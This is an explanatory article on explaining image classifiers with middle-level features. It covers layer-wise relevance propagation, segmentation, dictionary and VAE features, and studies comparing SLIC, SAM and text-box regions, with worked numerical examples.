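# Explaining image classifiers through middle-level features and concepts

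## What does it mean to explain an image classifier through middle-level features?

An image classifier is a program that picks a label for a picture from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which learn millions of numerical settings from labelled examples. Neither these settings nor the network's intermediate results have an obvious meaning to a person. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) try to explain the decisions of such classifiers, and every explanation needs units of some kind. These can be single pixels, single neurons inside the network, or something in between, such as an ear, a texture or a direction in the network's internal numbers.

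The term "middle-level input features" comes from a group at the University of Naples Federico II. *A general approach to compute the relevance of middle-level input features* (Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues, 2020) used it for parts of the input that stand out to human perception. *Exploiting auto-encoders and segmentation methods for middle-level explanations of image classification systems* (Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues, 2022) extended it to include more abstract properties such as shape, viewpoint and thickness.

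### From pixels to a decision

In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) used a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker with a spotted body and a red stripe on its head, to show what ordinary explanations leave out.

To a classifier the photograph is a grid of numbers. VGG-16, a network that recurs throughout this literature, takes 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, each with three colour values. The numbers pass through a sequence of layers. In the common type of network that Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, describe, each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero:

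$$a_k = \max\Big(0,\; b_k + \sum_j a_j w_{jk}\Big)$$

Here $a_j$ is the output of neuron $j$ in the layer below, $w_{jk}$ is the weight on the connection from $j$ to $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant called the bias. A layer's outputs for a given image are its activations. In a convolutional network, neurons that share weights but cover different positions form a channel, so their activations make a small map of where the channel's pattern occurs in the image.

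The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. With only two classes and logits of 4 and 2, the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. Each probability depends on the logits of all the classes, so the probability of "Northern Flicker" could rise only because another class's logit fell. This is a reason to explain a class's logit rather than its probability.

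### What a pixel heat map shows

The simplest way to find which pixels mattered is to compute the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Gradients work badly in deep networks. Samek and colleagues fed VGG-16 successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell and found that the gradient of the "barbell" score changed far more quickly than the score, so an explanation based on the gradient would be noisy.

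Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes another route. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the class score and pass it backwards through the network until every pixel has a share, which they call its relevance. If neuron $k$ already has relevance $R_k$, then neuron $i$ in the layer below receives from it

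$$R_{i\leftarrow k} = \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\; R_k$$

The fraction is neuron $i$'s share of the total input to neuron $k$. The procedure then adds up what neuron $i$ receives from all the neurons it feeds, and moves down a layer.

Suppose neuron $k$ has relevance 4 and two inputs. The first has activation 2 and weight 3, so it contributes 6. The second has activation 4 and weight 0.5, so it contributes 2. The total is 8, so the inputs receive relevance shares of 4 × 6/8 = 3 and 4 × 2/8 = 1. If the second weight were −0.5 instead, the contributions would be 6 and −2, the total would be 4, and the shares would be 6 and −2. In both cases the shares add up to 4. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it.

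Bach and colleagues compare this preservation of the total to a conservation law. Without bias terms, it holds through every layer, so the pixel relevances sum to the class score. But conservation alone does not make an explanation sensible. In their counterexample, the score is divided among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of their contributions. This preserves the total but gives every input the same sign as the prediction, so no pixel can count against it. The basic rule also produces very large relevances when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 6 and −5.9, a relevance of 4 splits into 240 and −236. Practical versions of LRP modify the fraction to avoid this.

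A heat map colours each pixel by the sign and size of its relevance. In Achtibat and colleagues' heat map for the Northern Flicker, relevance was strongest on the head, around the black eye and the red stripe.

### Some distinctions between methods

LRP is a post hoc method, which means that it analyses a finished classifier. The alternative is to build a model that people can read from the start, such as a decision tree. LRP is also local, because it explains the result for one image, while a global explanation covers a class or the whole classifier. Activation maximisation, for example, gives a global explanation by searching for an input that maximises a class score. The resulting prototype may show what the network treats as a typical woodpecker, but it helps little with a particular borderline photograph.

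Explanation methods also differ in how much access to the classifier they need. LRP is a white-box method, which means it needs the network's weights and activations. A model-agnostic method needs only inputs and outputs, so it works even when the classifier runs on somebody else's server. Occlusion, for example, covers a patch of the photograph with grey, records how far the score falls, and repeats this for every patch. It is slower than LRP. In a comparison by Samek and colleagues, occlusion produced 2.4 explanations per second on VGG-16, while LRP produced 204.

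Model-agnostic methods may also give explanations that don't reflect how the classifier reached its output. LIME, the best known of those that work with image regions, switches parts of the image on and off, records the classifier's outputs, and fits a simple linear surrogate to them, which is then used as the explanation. Apicella and colleagues objected in 2020 that nothing guarantees that the surrogate relies on the same features as the classifier. The classifier's output for the original image might have depended on a background detail from its training data, while its outputs for the altered copies followed some other pattern.

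### The case for the middle level

The Naples group's main argument is that a pixel map leaves its reader to work out which property of the picture the coloured area stands for. LRP assigns numbers to pixels, but people do not think about birds in terms of pixels. Apicella and colleagues call this work a "significant interpretive burden".

The flicker's heat map marks the eye and the stripe, but it does not show whether colour or shape was decisive, or how much the head mattered compared with the plumage. Achtibat and colleagues found that heat maps for other bird species also almost always highlighted the head or upper body. They then split the relevance by channel and looked at the images for which each channel mattered most. The most relevant property for the flicker was the dotted texture on its torso, which a reader of the heat map would probably not have ranked first. The researchers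 acknowledge that the labels "dots" and "red spot" are their own subjective readings of the example images.

A coarser heat map is easier to read but does not solve the problem. Samek and colleagues used the size of the compressed image file as a rough measure of how much a reader must take in from a heat map. Occlusion maps for VGG-16 averaged about 700 bytes and LRP maps about 1,800, but the smaller maps mark only rough locations. Middle-level features that are simply regions have the same limit. A segment around the flicker's head identifies a part the viewer can name, but does not show whether its colour or its shape mattered, which only features that stand for properties can settle.

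Individual neurons often can't serve as middle-level features, because a network may not have one neuron for red stripes and another for dots. In ResNet50, a widely used classifier, Dreyer and colleagues found in 2024 a neuron that responded strongly to both lipstick and wild boars, and another that responded to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites these cases to illustrate how linear algebra allows a layer to spread several concepts over the same neurons in different proportions and the next layer to separate them again. The network therefore doesn't need one neuron per concept to produce its outputs.

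Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A common explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. The problem persists in recent models. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) shows a neuron with unrelated triggers in the last layer of DINOv2, a large vision model, and shows that such a neuron can be divided into more coherent subunits according to what drives it in the layer below. Polysemanticity is therefore a reason not to interpret neurons one at a time, but we can still learn from looking inside the network.

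### Cues that match no human part

A classifier's reasons may not fit into units that people recognise, although the argument for the middle level assumes that they will. Training rewards a network for correct labels, and the network can use any pattern that predicts them.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested how accurately a classifier can work from patterns people can't perceive. They altered each training image, by an amount people can hardly see, so that a standard classifier assigned it to a different class. Then they relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with pictures of dogs labelled "cat". They trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, it reached 63.3%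 accuracy, against 95.3% after normal training. On a restricted version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the figures were 87.9% and 96.6%.

These results come from the version with random new labels. Gabriel Goh later showed that a little of the accuracy could come from visible features that still correlated with those labels. A stricter version rules out this explanation by using a fixed rule to derive each new label from the old one, so that the visible features pointed to a wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7% and 64.4%.

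Ilyas and colleagues conclude that, for networks trained in the standard way, we should not expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to what the network computes. Forcing an explanation into human terms would hide cues that the network uses. Their experiment shows that imperceptible cues exist and are enough for a good deal of classification, but it does not measure how much an ordinary decision about one photograph depends on them, so it supports a somewhat narrower claim. Such cues are still a risk for explanations that use middle-level features. If a classifier relied on an invisible pattern in the flicker's feathers, an explanation by regions would credit "the wing", and the viewer would think of the visible markings.

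According to *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), a method for finding minimal sets of concepts that preserve a prediction, the concepts in intermediate layers rarely match features such as pointy ears or vertical pupils, even where those would help with the task. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite mixed activations as combinations of cleaner features, and then asked participants to click where a given feature would occur in a new image. On a scale where chance is 50, features from a conventionally trained vision transformer scored 86 and those from DINOv2 scored 71. People can therefore partly interpret such features, but how well depends on the network.

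### Features from the image or concepts from the network

Middle-level methods differ in where they get their features. Some extract features from the image without using the classifier, for instance by segmentation, with a dictionary of parts or with an autoencoder, and only then estimate how much each feature contributed to the classifier's output. The Naples methods work this way, as does LIME, which uses superpixels (connected regions of similar pixels) as its features.

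Other methods look for concepts in the classifier's activations, usually as directions. A concept activation vector, for example, is a direction found using example images. A concept in this sense need not have a human name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, also uses the word for units that people cannot describe.

In 2022, Apicella and colleagues defended the image side by arguing that explanations can become circular if their concepts are computed from the classifier under explanation. They called this a "short-circuit", because the explanation's terms are closely tied to the thing they should explain. For example, if a network has merged cows with the grass they usually stand on, a method that looks for concepts in its activations may return cow and grass as a single unit. The viewer would learn little from knowing that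 this unit influenced the decision. Apicella and colleagues added that a concept defined by outside examples may not be present in the image at all, so the viewer again has to find the connection.

The Naples group offers this as an argument, not an experimental result. The argument applies most clearly to concepts that an algorithm extracts from activations without human help. When a person chooses the example images, the vocabulary comes from outside the network, although the direction for each concept is still derived from the network's activations. In the group's own method, only the features are independent of the classifier. The relevance scores must depend on the classifier to describe it, and the method computes them by propagation through the classifier's layers.

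Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations*, make the opposite complaint, that standard segmentation algorithms follow edges and colours and may overlook the divisions that matter to the classifier. They instead enlarge the activations from several layers to the size of the image, join them into one list of numbers per pixel, and cluster pixels with similar lists. In a photograph of a person beside a car, the standard algorithms give parts of the person their own segments, while the activation-based method groups the person with the wheels. The picture comes from STL-10, whose ten classes include cars but not people, and Boubekki and colleagues infer that the person is not useful information for the network.

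That inference is shaky because the person gets a segment of her own with a different choice of layers, or with ten clusters instead of five, and the clustering also varies from run to run. A conventional segmentation doesn't leave anything out, because its segments together cover every pixel, but it can group the pixels wrongly.

Boubekki and colleagues provide better support for the reply. They clustered activations across all the training images of birds, and one cluster grouped heads, tails, long feathers, eyes and, in one picture, a watermark. Segmenting a single photograph would not have produced that group, and the watermark is the kind of accidental cue an explanation should expose. On correctly classified images, LRP gave the cluster an average relevance of 0.328, against 0.182 for the others, though another heat-map method, Grad-CAM++, ranked it below them. The cluster also illustrates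 the Naples complaint, because a viewer who learns that it mattered still has to work out what a tail and a watermark have in common.

Some methods draw on both sources. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) tests whether a network recognises a cow by its body or by the grassland. It divides the photograph into superpixels, finds those that the network associates with example images of grassland, and measures how much they overlap with the regions that drove the decision. Achtibat and colleagues divided the Northern Flicker image into superpixels and recorded which channels were most relevant in each. The "red spot" and "black eyes" channels dominated the head, and "dots" dominated the upper body. "Red spot" also ranked second in the tail, where the feathers have a red stripe.

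## How are middle-level features defined and extracted from an image?

The Naples group wanted one definition that covers both a region, such as a bird's head, and a property, such as the thickness of a pen stroke. They defined features by what it takes to rebuild the image. In 2020, Apicella and colleagues described an image $\mathbf{x}$, which is a list of pixel values, by a set of features $V = \{\mathbf{v}^1, \dots, \mathbf{v}^m\}$ and a list of numbers $\mathbf{u}$ with one value per feature. A decoder $D$ is a function that turns these back into the image:

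$$D(V, \mathbf{u}) = \mathbf{x}$$

In 2022, Apicella and colleagues added an encoder $E$, a function that computes the feature values from the image. An encoder and a decoder together form an auto-encoder. Most auto-encoders rebuild an image only approximately, so the method adds back whatever is missing, which is the residual $\mathbf{r}$:

$$\mathbf{x} = D(E(\mathbf{x})) + \mathbf{r}$$

With the residual included, the classifier receives exactly the original image, so its output is the one that needs explaining. The method computes the residual once per image and keeps it constant. If it recomputed the residual whenever a feature value changed, the residual would cancel the change, and no feature could affect the classifier's output.

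Under this definition, the features may overlap, number in the thousands, and have no names. The only other requirement is that a method such as LRP can pass relevance back through the decoder. Whether the features mean anything to a person depends on how they are found, and the Naples group tried four ways of finding them.

A small example shows how these differ. A 2 × 2 image has brightness 1 and 2 in the top row and 1 and 4 in the bottom row, so $\mathbf{x} = (1, 2, 1, 4)$. A toy classifier computes a class score by subtracting pixel 1 from pixel 2, which gives 2 − 1 = 1 for this image.

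### Flat segmentation

The regions of a segmentation cover the whole image without overlapping. Each region becomes a feature, which is a copy of the image with every pixel outside the region set to zero. If $\mathbf{p}^h$ is a mask with 1 inside region $h$ and 0 outside it, then

$$\mathbf{v}^h = \mathbf{p}^h \odot \mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathbf{x} = \sum_{h=1}^{m} u_h \mathbf{v}^h \quad \text{with every } u_h = 1$$

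where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. In the example, the regions {1,2} and {3,4} give the features (1, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 4). Their sum is the image, so the residual is zero.

The encoding is a list of ones for every image, because the features themselves contain all the information. The decoder must therefore be rebuilt for each image, and region 7 of one photograph does not correspond to region 7 of another.

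The 2020 version used Quickshift, the segmentation algorithm that LIME also used. Quickshift and its main alternative, SLIC, both treat a pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position. Quickshift estimates how crowded the area around each point is and links the point to the nearest one in a more crowded area. Pixels whose links lead to the same density peak form a superpixel. SLIC starts from a chosen number of centres. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) describes how it then assigns each pixel to the closest centre, recalculates the centres, and repeats both steps until the centres stop moving. Neither algorithm uses information about objects, so the ear of a black cat on a black sofa may end up in the same superpixel as part of the sofa.

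### Hierarchical segmentation

A flat segmentation has a single level of detail. Large regions may not show which part of an object mattered, while small ones may be hard to recognise. Running SLIC twice, with 10 and then 40 centres, would not connect the two levels, because a small superpixel may cross the border of a large one.

In 2022, Apicella and colleagues used an algorithm that satisfies two principles. Under the causality principle, a contour present at one scale is also present at every finer scale. Under the location principle, contours stay in place when the number of regions falls. As a result, every coarse region is made up of whole finer regions.

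Such a hierarchy can be written as a neural network that needs no training. Suppose the coarse regions of the four-pixel image are {1,2} and {3,4}, and the finer ones are {1,2}, {3} and {4}. The first layer connects coarse regions (rows) to finer regions (columns), with weight 1 where the finer region lies inside the coarse one and 0 elsewhere:

$$W^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

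The next layer connects the finer regions to their pixels in the same way, and the last layer multiplies each pixel by its brightness. All biases are zero, and each neuron outputs its sum unchanged. The input (1, 1) becomes (1, 1, 1), then (1, 1, 1, 1), and finally (1, 2, 1, 4).

This form lets a single backward pass score both the large regions and their parts, because relevance from the classifier passes through every level. The Naples group used three levels. They picked the most relevant coarse region, then the most relevant region inside it, and then the most relevant region inside that one. For a photograph of a dog, this could lead from the dog to its head and then to an ear.

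### Sparse dictionaries

Regions belong to one image, whereas a dictionary contains pieces that can be reused in many. Dictionary learning starts from $n$ training images, which form the columns of a table $X$. It looks for a table $V$, whose $k$ columns are called atoms, and a table $U$ of values, so that the product $VU$ is close to $X$. The 2020 paper states the problem as

$$\min_{U,V}\; \lVert X - VU \rVert_F^2 + \gamma_1 \sum_{i=1}^{k} \Omega_V(\mathbf{v}_i) \quad \text{subject to } \Omega_U(\mathbf{u}_j) < \gamma_2 \text{ for every image } j$$

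The first term is the reconstruction error, which is the sum of squared differences over all pixels of all images. $\Omega_V$ is a penalty on the atoms, and $\Omega_U$ is a limit on the values. Suitable choices of the two favour atoms with few non-zero pixels and images built from few atoms. $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ control how strict they are.

Without these terms, the problem amounts to principal component analysis (PCA), whose patterns usually spread over the whole image and partly cancel one another. Apicella and colleagues used structured sparse PCA, which penalises atoms whose non-zero pixels are scattered. An atom learned from aligned faces can therefore look like a mouth or an eyebrow.

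To describe a new image, the method keeps the dictionary and solves only for the values. Suppose the dictionary has the atoms (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 3), and their values for the example image are 1.5 and 1.2. The rebuilt image is

$$1.5 \times (1,1,0,0) + 1.2 \times (0,0,1,3) = (1.5,\; 1.5,\; 1.2,\; 3.6)$$

and the residual is (−0.5, 0.5, −0.2, 0.4). The value with the smallest error for the second atom would have been 1.3, but the sum is exact either way, because the residual makes up any difference. In the network version of the decoder, the atoms are the weights and the residual is the bias.

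A small residual can still have a large effect on the classifier's score. In the rebuilt image, pixels 1 and 2 are equally bright, so the toy classifier gives it a score of 0. The original image's score of 1 therefore comes entirely from the residual, which accounts for only about 3% of the image's squared brightness. An explanation using the regions {1,2} and {3,4} would instead attribute this score to the top row. An explanation in terms of atoms can miss what the classifier uses if the dictionary has no atom for it.

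Dictionaries have two other practical limits. Learning one from a large dataset takes a lot of computation, so the Naples group tested this version on JAFFE, a small collection of facial expressions. Each atom also has a fixed position. This works for aligned faces, but a bird's head can appear anywhere in a photograph, so it would need a separate atom for each position. However, the values are comparable between images, because the same atom can be strong in one face and weak in another.

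### Variational auto-encoders

A variational auto-encoder (VAE) replaces the fixed atoms with a trained neural network. Its encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called latent variables, and its decoder turns the list back into an image. For each latent variable $h_i$ the encoder produces a range of likely values instead of a single number. The β-VAE, which Apicella and colleagues chose in 2022, trains both networks to maximise

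$$\mathbb{E}_{q(\mathbf{h}|\mathbf{x})}\big[\log p(\mathbf{x}|\mathbf{h})\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\mathbf{h}|\mathbf{x}) \,\|\, p(\mathbf{h})\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second measures how far the encoder's ranges $q(\mathbf{h}|\mathbf{x})$ depart from a standard bell curve $p(\mathbf{h})$ that is the same for every image. The encoder can store information about a particular image only by departing from this curve, so $\beta$ sets the penalty for storing information. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives an ordinary VAE. A larger $\beta$ encourages the network to store separate factors of variation, such as size and colour, in separate variables, which researchers call disentanglement.

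The formula does not refer to human concepts, however, so a person has to change a variable and look at the decoded images to find out what it represents. The Naples group trained a β-VAE with ten latent variables on photographs of faces, and changing the two most relevant variables seemed to alter the length and style of the hair. Ten variables cannot encode every detail of a face, so the residual contains the rest.

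Changing a latent variable in a VAE can alter the whole image, whereas changing a region's coefficient alters only the pixels in that region, because the feature is zero everywhere else. In the VAE's decoder, each latent variable feeds neurons that feed further neurons, until it can influence every pixel. A simple decoder for the four-pixel image could have a variable $b$ for overall brightness and a variable $c$ for the contrast between the rows, and produce $(b-c,\, b-c,\, b+c,\, b+c)$. With $b = 2$ and $c = 0.5$ it gives (1.5, 1.5, 2.5, 2.5), and raising $b$ by 1 brightens all four pixels. A real decoder is also non-linear, so the same change to a latent variable can look different on two faces.

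Disturbing a latent variable may change the whole image, so latent variables can represent properties that have no single location, such as lighting or viewpoint. This also makes them harder to test against regions, because replacing a region with noise damages only one part of the image. The Naples group therefore did not compare their VAE features with LIME's superpixels.

### How the choice of segmentation changes an explanation

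If we use regions as features, we still have to choose which ones. In the four-pixel image, the rows {1,2} and {3,4} contribute 1 and 0 to the toy classifier's score, while the columns {1,3} and {2,4} contribute −1 and 2. Only the columns reveal that part of the image counts against the class, because when we use rows, the positive and negative evidence falls in one region and partly cancels.

Pihlgren and Främling measured how much this choice matters. They explained the decisions of three networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using more than 300 combinations of segmentation, sampling and scoring formula. For each explanation, they erased the pixels in order of the influence the explanation assigned them, once from least to most influential and once from most to least. Their quality score is the average class probability in the first run minus the average in the second.

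Replacing a 7 × 7 grid with 49 SLIC superpixels raised the score by 2.2 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the formula. With SLIC, the four formulas that Pihlgren and Främling tested under all sampling schemes all scored between 17.1 and 18.0. The number of altered images mattered more than the segmentation method or the formula. With random sampling, increasing the number of altered copies per photograph from 50 to several thousand raised one formula's score from 16.0 to 25.6. The comparison measures only the effect on the classifier, and the researchers caution that nobody knows how well such scores predict usefulness to people.

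In *MOXIE*, Chowdhury and Dubey (2026) compared ways of segmenting medical images while keeping the classifier and search method fixed. They searched for sets of regions that preserve the classifier's confidence while showing as few regions as possible. They divided each image into about 100 regions with SLIC, with Watershed or Felzenszwalb, which produce regions of very unequal size, or with a Voronoi pattern that ignores the image's content. On 50 blood cell images, the average quality of the trade-off between confidence and number of regions, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.51 for SLIC, 0.55 for Voronoi, 0.67 for Felzenszwalb and 0.68 for Watershed.

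Watershed and Felzenszwalb may have come out ahead because the researchers counted regions. In the examples they show, these two methods kept fewer regions, but the regions were larger and covered more of the image. An explanation with five regions is therefore not necessarily shorter than one with ten. On skin lesions, all four methods scored between 0.92 and 0.94, mainly because the classifier kept nearly full confidence on 38 of the 50 images with about 1% of the picture visible. That dataset is therefore of little use for comparing segmentation methods.

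### SLIC compared with Segment Anything

Segment Anything (SAM) is a neural network from Meta trained to outline objects and their parts. Given a point in a photograph, it returns masks for whatever is there. It can separate a black cat from a black sofa where an algorithm based on colour and position might fail.

SAM's masks overlap heavily, so they must be processed before they form a flat segmentation. According to Yang and Gong (2025), in *Re-purposing SAM into Efficient Visual Projectors for MLLM-Based Referring Image Segmentation*, each point yields three nested masks, for a whole object, a part and a smaller part. A grid of points gives up to 150 masks per image on average. Adding them up would count some pixels more than once. In the four-pixel image, the masks {1,2} and {2,3,4} would add up to (1, 4, 1, 4), which doubles pixel 2. Yang and Gong keep the largest masks first and use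 smaller ones only where no larger one is available, which leaves about 40 regions. *Beyond Pixels* (2024) instead uses the nesting to arrange SAM's regions in a hierarchy for LIME.

SAM regions follow the outlines of objects better than superpixels do. Yang and Gong used both in a system that finds the object a phrase describes. With about 40 regions per image, its accuracy on three standard test sets was 75.9, 65.8 and 70.0 with SLIC superpixels, and 81.5, 75.0 and 76.0 with SAM regions. *SPiXSeg* (2026) outlines objects by selecting regions. Replacing its SAM 3.1 regions with EPOC superpixels lowered the best accuracy it could reach by about 9 points.

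But good outlines of objects do not guarantee good explanations. In *Less is More*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) ran one explanation method on SAM's regions and on 49 superpixels from SLICO, a variant of SLIC. In a deletion test on 5,000 photographs that the vision-language model CLIP had classified correctly, superpixels averaged 0.093 and SAM 0.191, where lower is better. In the reverse test, insertion, which adds regions in order of importance, superpixels scored 0.744 and SAM 0.715, where higher is better. Superpixels also scored better on both tests with a second model, but with a third, SAM was better at insertion and much worse at deletion.

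Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to SAM regions that are too large and mix helpful with harmful evidence. If a whole dog is one region, the explanation cannot separate its ears from its collar. The number of regions may also play a part, since they could not control how many SAM produced. With superpixels, going from 49 to 100 regions improved the deletion score only from 0.128 to 0.120, while the time per image rose from 20 to 158 seconds.

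SAM did better on photographs that the models had misclassified, where the task was to find a small part of the image that would restore the correct answer. With at most a quarter of the image visible, CLIP's confidence in the true class averaged 0.644 with SAM's regions and 0.568 with superpixels. Regions that contain one complete object seem to help isolate it from distractions but make it harder to rank the evidence within it.

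### Superpixels on document images

Superpixels suit photographs because objects in them often differ in colour from their surroundings, whereas a scanned invoice is mostly black marks on white paper. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (September 2026), Telnoff, Boros and colleagues tested how changing only the segmentation affects LIME explanations of document images.

They trained a ResNet-50 on the 320,000 training images of RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents in 16 categories, and explained its decisions on invoices, budgets and forms, which it often confused. Besides Quickshift and SLIC, they tried boxes around the text found by character-recognition software, a 4 × 4 grid, and combinations in which a grid divides the space outside the boxes. They measured insertion and deletion, how well the rankings of regions agreed when LIME ran again with new random samples, and how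 closely LIME's linear surrogate fitted the classifier's outputs ($R^2$).

| Regions | Agreement between runs | Surrogate fit ($R^2$) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
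| Text boxes and one background region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Text boxes alone did better than both superpixel methods on every measure. Telnoff and colleagues conclude that regions should match the structure of a document, but the table supports this only in part. The 4 × 4 grid had the highest agreement between runs, even though it does not depend on the content of the page. Adding progressively finer grids to the text boxes lowered agreement until it was below SLIC's. Much of the stability therefore seems to come from having few regions, since LIME then has fewer coefficients to estimate from the same number of samples.

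The treatment of the background also affects the scores. Text boxes alone do not cover the page, so under the decoder definition the rest of the page is a residual. When the researchers added a single region for everything outside the boxes, insertion fell from 0.764 to 0.179 and deletion worsened from 0.031 to 0.359. The boxes had not changed, so much of their advantage in these two tests must depend on leaving the background out.

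The study's best evidence for matching regions to content comes from a known flaw in the RVL-CDIP dataset, where many documents carry an identification code that reveals their category. Earlier research found that classifiers often rely on this code. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 images by hand, and in 15 of them the explanation with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region. With SLIC regions, the code ranked in the top five for only 5 of those 15 documents. In the other 10, its average rank was about 39, and in one case it was 71st.

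The researchers selected these 15 documents by the result for text boxes, so the comparison does not show how often SLIC finds a code that the boxes miss. In their example images, the code is small and SLIC merges it with the blank paper around it, which probably explains the difference. Someone looking for shortcuts in the classifier would probably overlook a code merged in this way.

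## How is a relevance score assigned to each feature?

Once we can rebuild an image from its features, we can treat the decoder as extra layers in front of the classifier and continue LRP through them. Apicella and colleagues proposed this in 2020 as Middle-Level Feature Relevance (MLFR) and generalised it in 2022 as General MLF Explanations (GMLF). MLFR works only with LRP, while GMLF can use any method that produces a relevance map and works on both the classifier and the decoder. The 2022 experiments still used LRP.

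### Passing relevance back through the decoder

GMLF has six steps:

1. Run the classifier $M$ on the image $\mathbf{x}$ and record its output.
2. Build an encoder $E$ and a decoder $D$ for the chosen type of feature.
3. Compute the feature values $\mathbf{u} = E(\mathbf{x})$.
4. Compute the residual $\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{x} - D(\mathbf{u})$.
5. Join the decoder, the residual and the classifier into one network, which computes $M(D(\mathbf{u}) + \mathbf{r})$.
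6. Start from the class score and propagate relevance backwards through the joined network until it reaches $\mathbf{u}$.

Suppose a new linear classifier scores the earlier four-pixel image $\mathbf{x} = (1, 2, 1, 4)$ by multiplying the pixels by the weights (2, −1, 3, 0.5) and adding the results. The score is 2 − 2 + 3 + 2 = 5. Because the classifier has only one layer, the basic LRP rule gives each pixel its own term in this sum, so the pixel relevances are 2, −2, 3 and 2.

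If the features are the segments {1,2} and {3,4}, they receive relevances of 0 and 5. The classifier used the top row, but pixel 1 added 2 to the score and pixel 2 subtracted 2, so their contributions cancel within segment {1,2}.

The dictionary atoms (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 3) have the values 1.5 and 1.2 and leave the residual (−0.5, 0.5, −0.2, 0.4). LRP now divides each pixel's relevance according to what made up its brightness. Pixel 1 has brightness 1, of which the first atom supplies 1.5 and the residual −0.5. The atom therefore receives 1.5/1 × 2 = 3, and the residual receives −0.5/1 × 2 = −1. The same calculation for all four pixels gives:

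| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First atom | 3 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Second atom | 0 | 0 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| Residual | −1 | −0.5 | −0.6 | 0.2 | −1.9 |
| Pixel relevance | 2 | −2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The atoms together receive 6.9, which is more than the class score, and the residual, which no feature explains, receives the remaining −1.9. The algorithm returns only the relevances of the features, so a reader would not learn from its output that the dictionary does not capture some of the evidence against the class.

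The network version of the decoder stores the residual as a bias, which the table includes in each pixel's total. A version of LRP that leaves the bias out of the denominator would pass each pixel's whole relevance to the one atom that covers it. The atoms would then receive 0 and 5, like the segments, and these values would include the residual's share. Relevances for atoms are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the software treats biases.

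### A segment's relevance is the sum of its pixels' relevances

The segment scores above equal the sums of the pixel relevances, and under the basic LRP rule this is always so. Let pixel $j$ have relevance $R_j$ and lie in segment $s$. The decoder computes its brightness as $x_j = \sum_h u_h v^h_j$, where every $u_h$ is 1. The feature for segment $s$ contains the pixel's original brightness, so $v^s_j = x_j$, and every other feature is zero at this pixel. The share that segment $s$ receives from pixel $j$ is then

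$$R_{s \leftarrow j} = \frac{u_s v^s_j}{\sum_h u_h v^h_j}\, R_j = \frac{x_j}{x_j}\, R_j = R_j$$

Adding these shares over the segment gives

$$R_s = \sum_{j \in s} R_j$$

A pixel with zero brightness would give zero divided by zero, but such a pixel contributes nothing to the classifier's first layer and has no relevance to pass on.

For flat segments, MLFR gives each superpixel the same score as summing an ordinary LRP heat map over it, so the decoder isn't needed. The summed scores may be easier to read, but they contain less information than the heat map because positive and negative relevance within a superpixel can cancel out.

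In one of the 2020 examples, a photograph of a Bedlington terrier with several parts of people in view, Apicella and colleagues reported that their method agreed with LRP in highlighting the dog's face, while LIME gave a different result. This agreement is not independent evidence that LIME was wrong, because a method that adds up LRP scores will nearly always agree with LRP.

The decoder is more useful when features overlap or have no fixed location, because there is then no obvious way to divide a heat map among them. However, LRP still assigns relevance to the pixels before propagating it through the decoder, so errors in the pixel scores carry over to the feature scores.

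They also inherit the choice of LRP rule. In 2022 the group used the α-β rule, which distributes positive and negative contributions separately. If $z_{ik}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $k$, and the signs + and − mark its positive and negative parts, then

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \left( \alpha \frac{z^+_{ik}}{\sum_h z^+_{hk}} - \beta \frac{z^-_{ik}}{\sum_h z^-_{hk}} \right) R_k \quad \text{with } \alpha - \beta = 1$$

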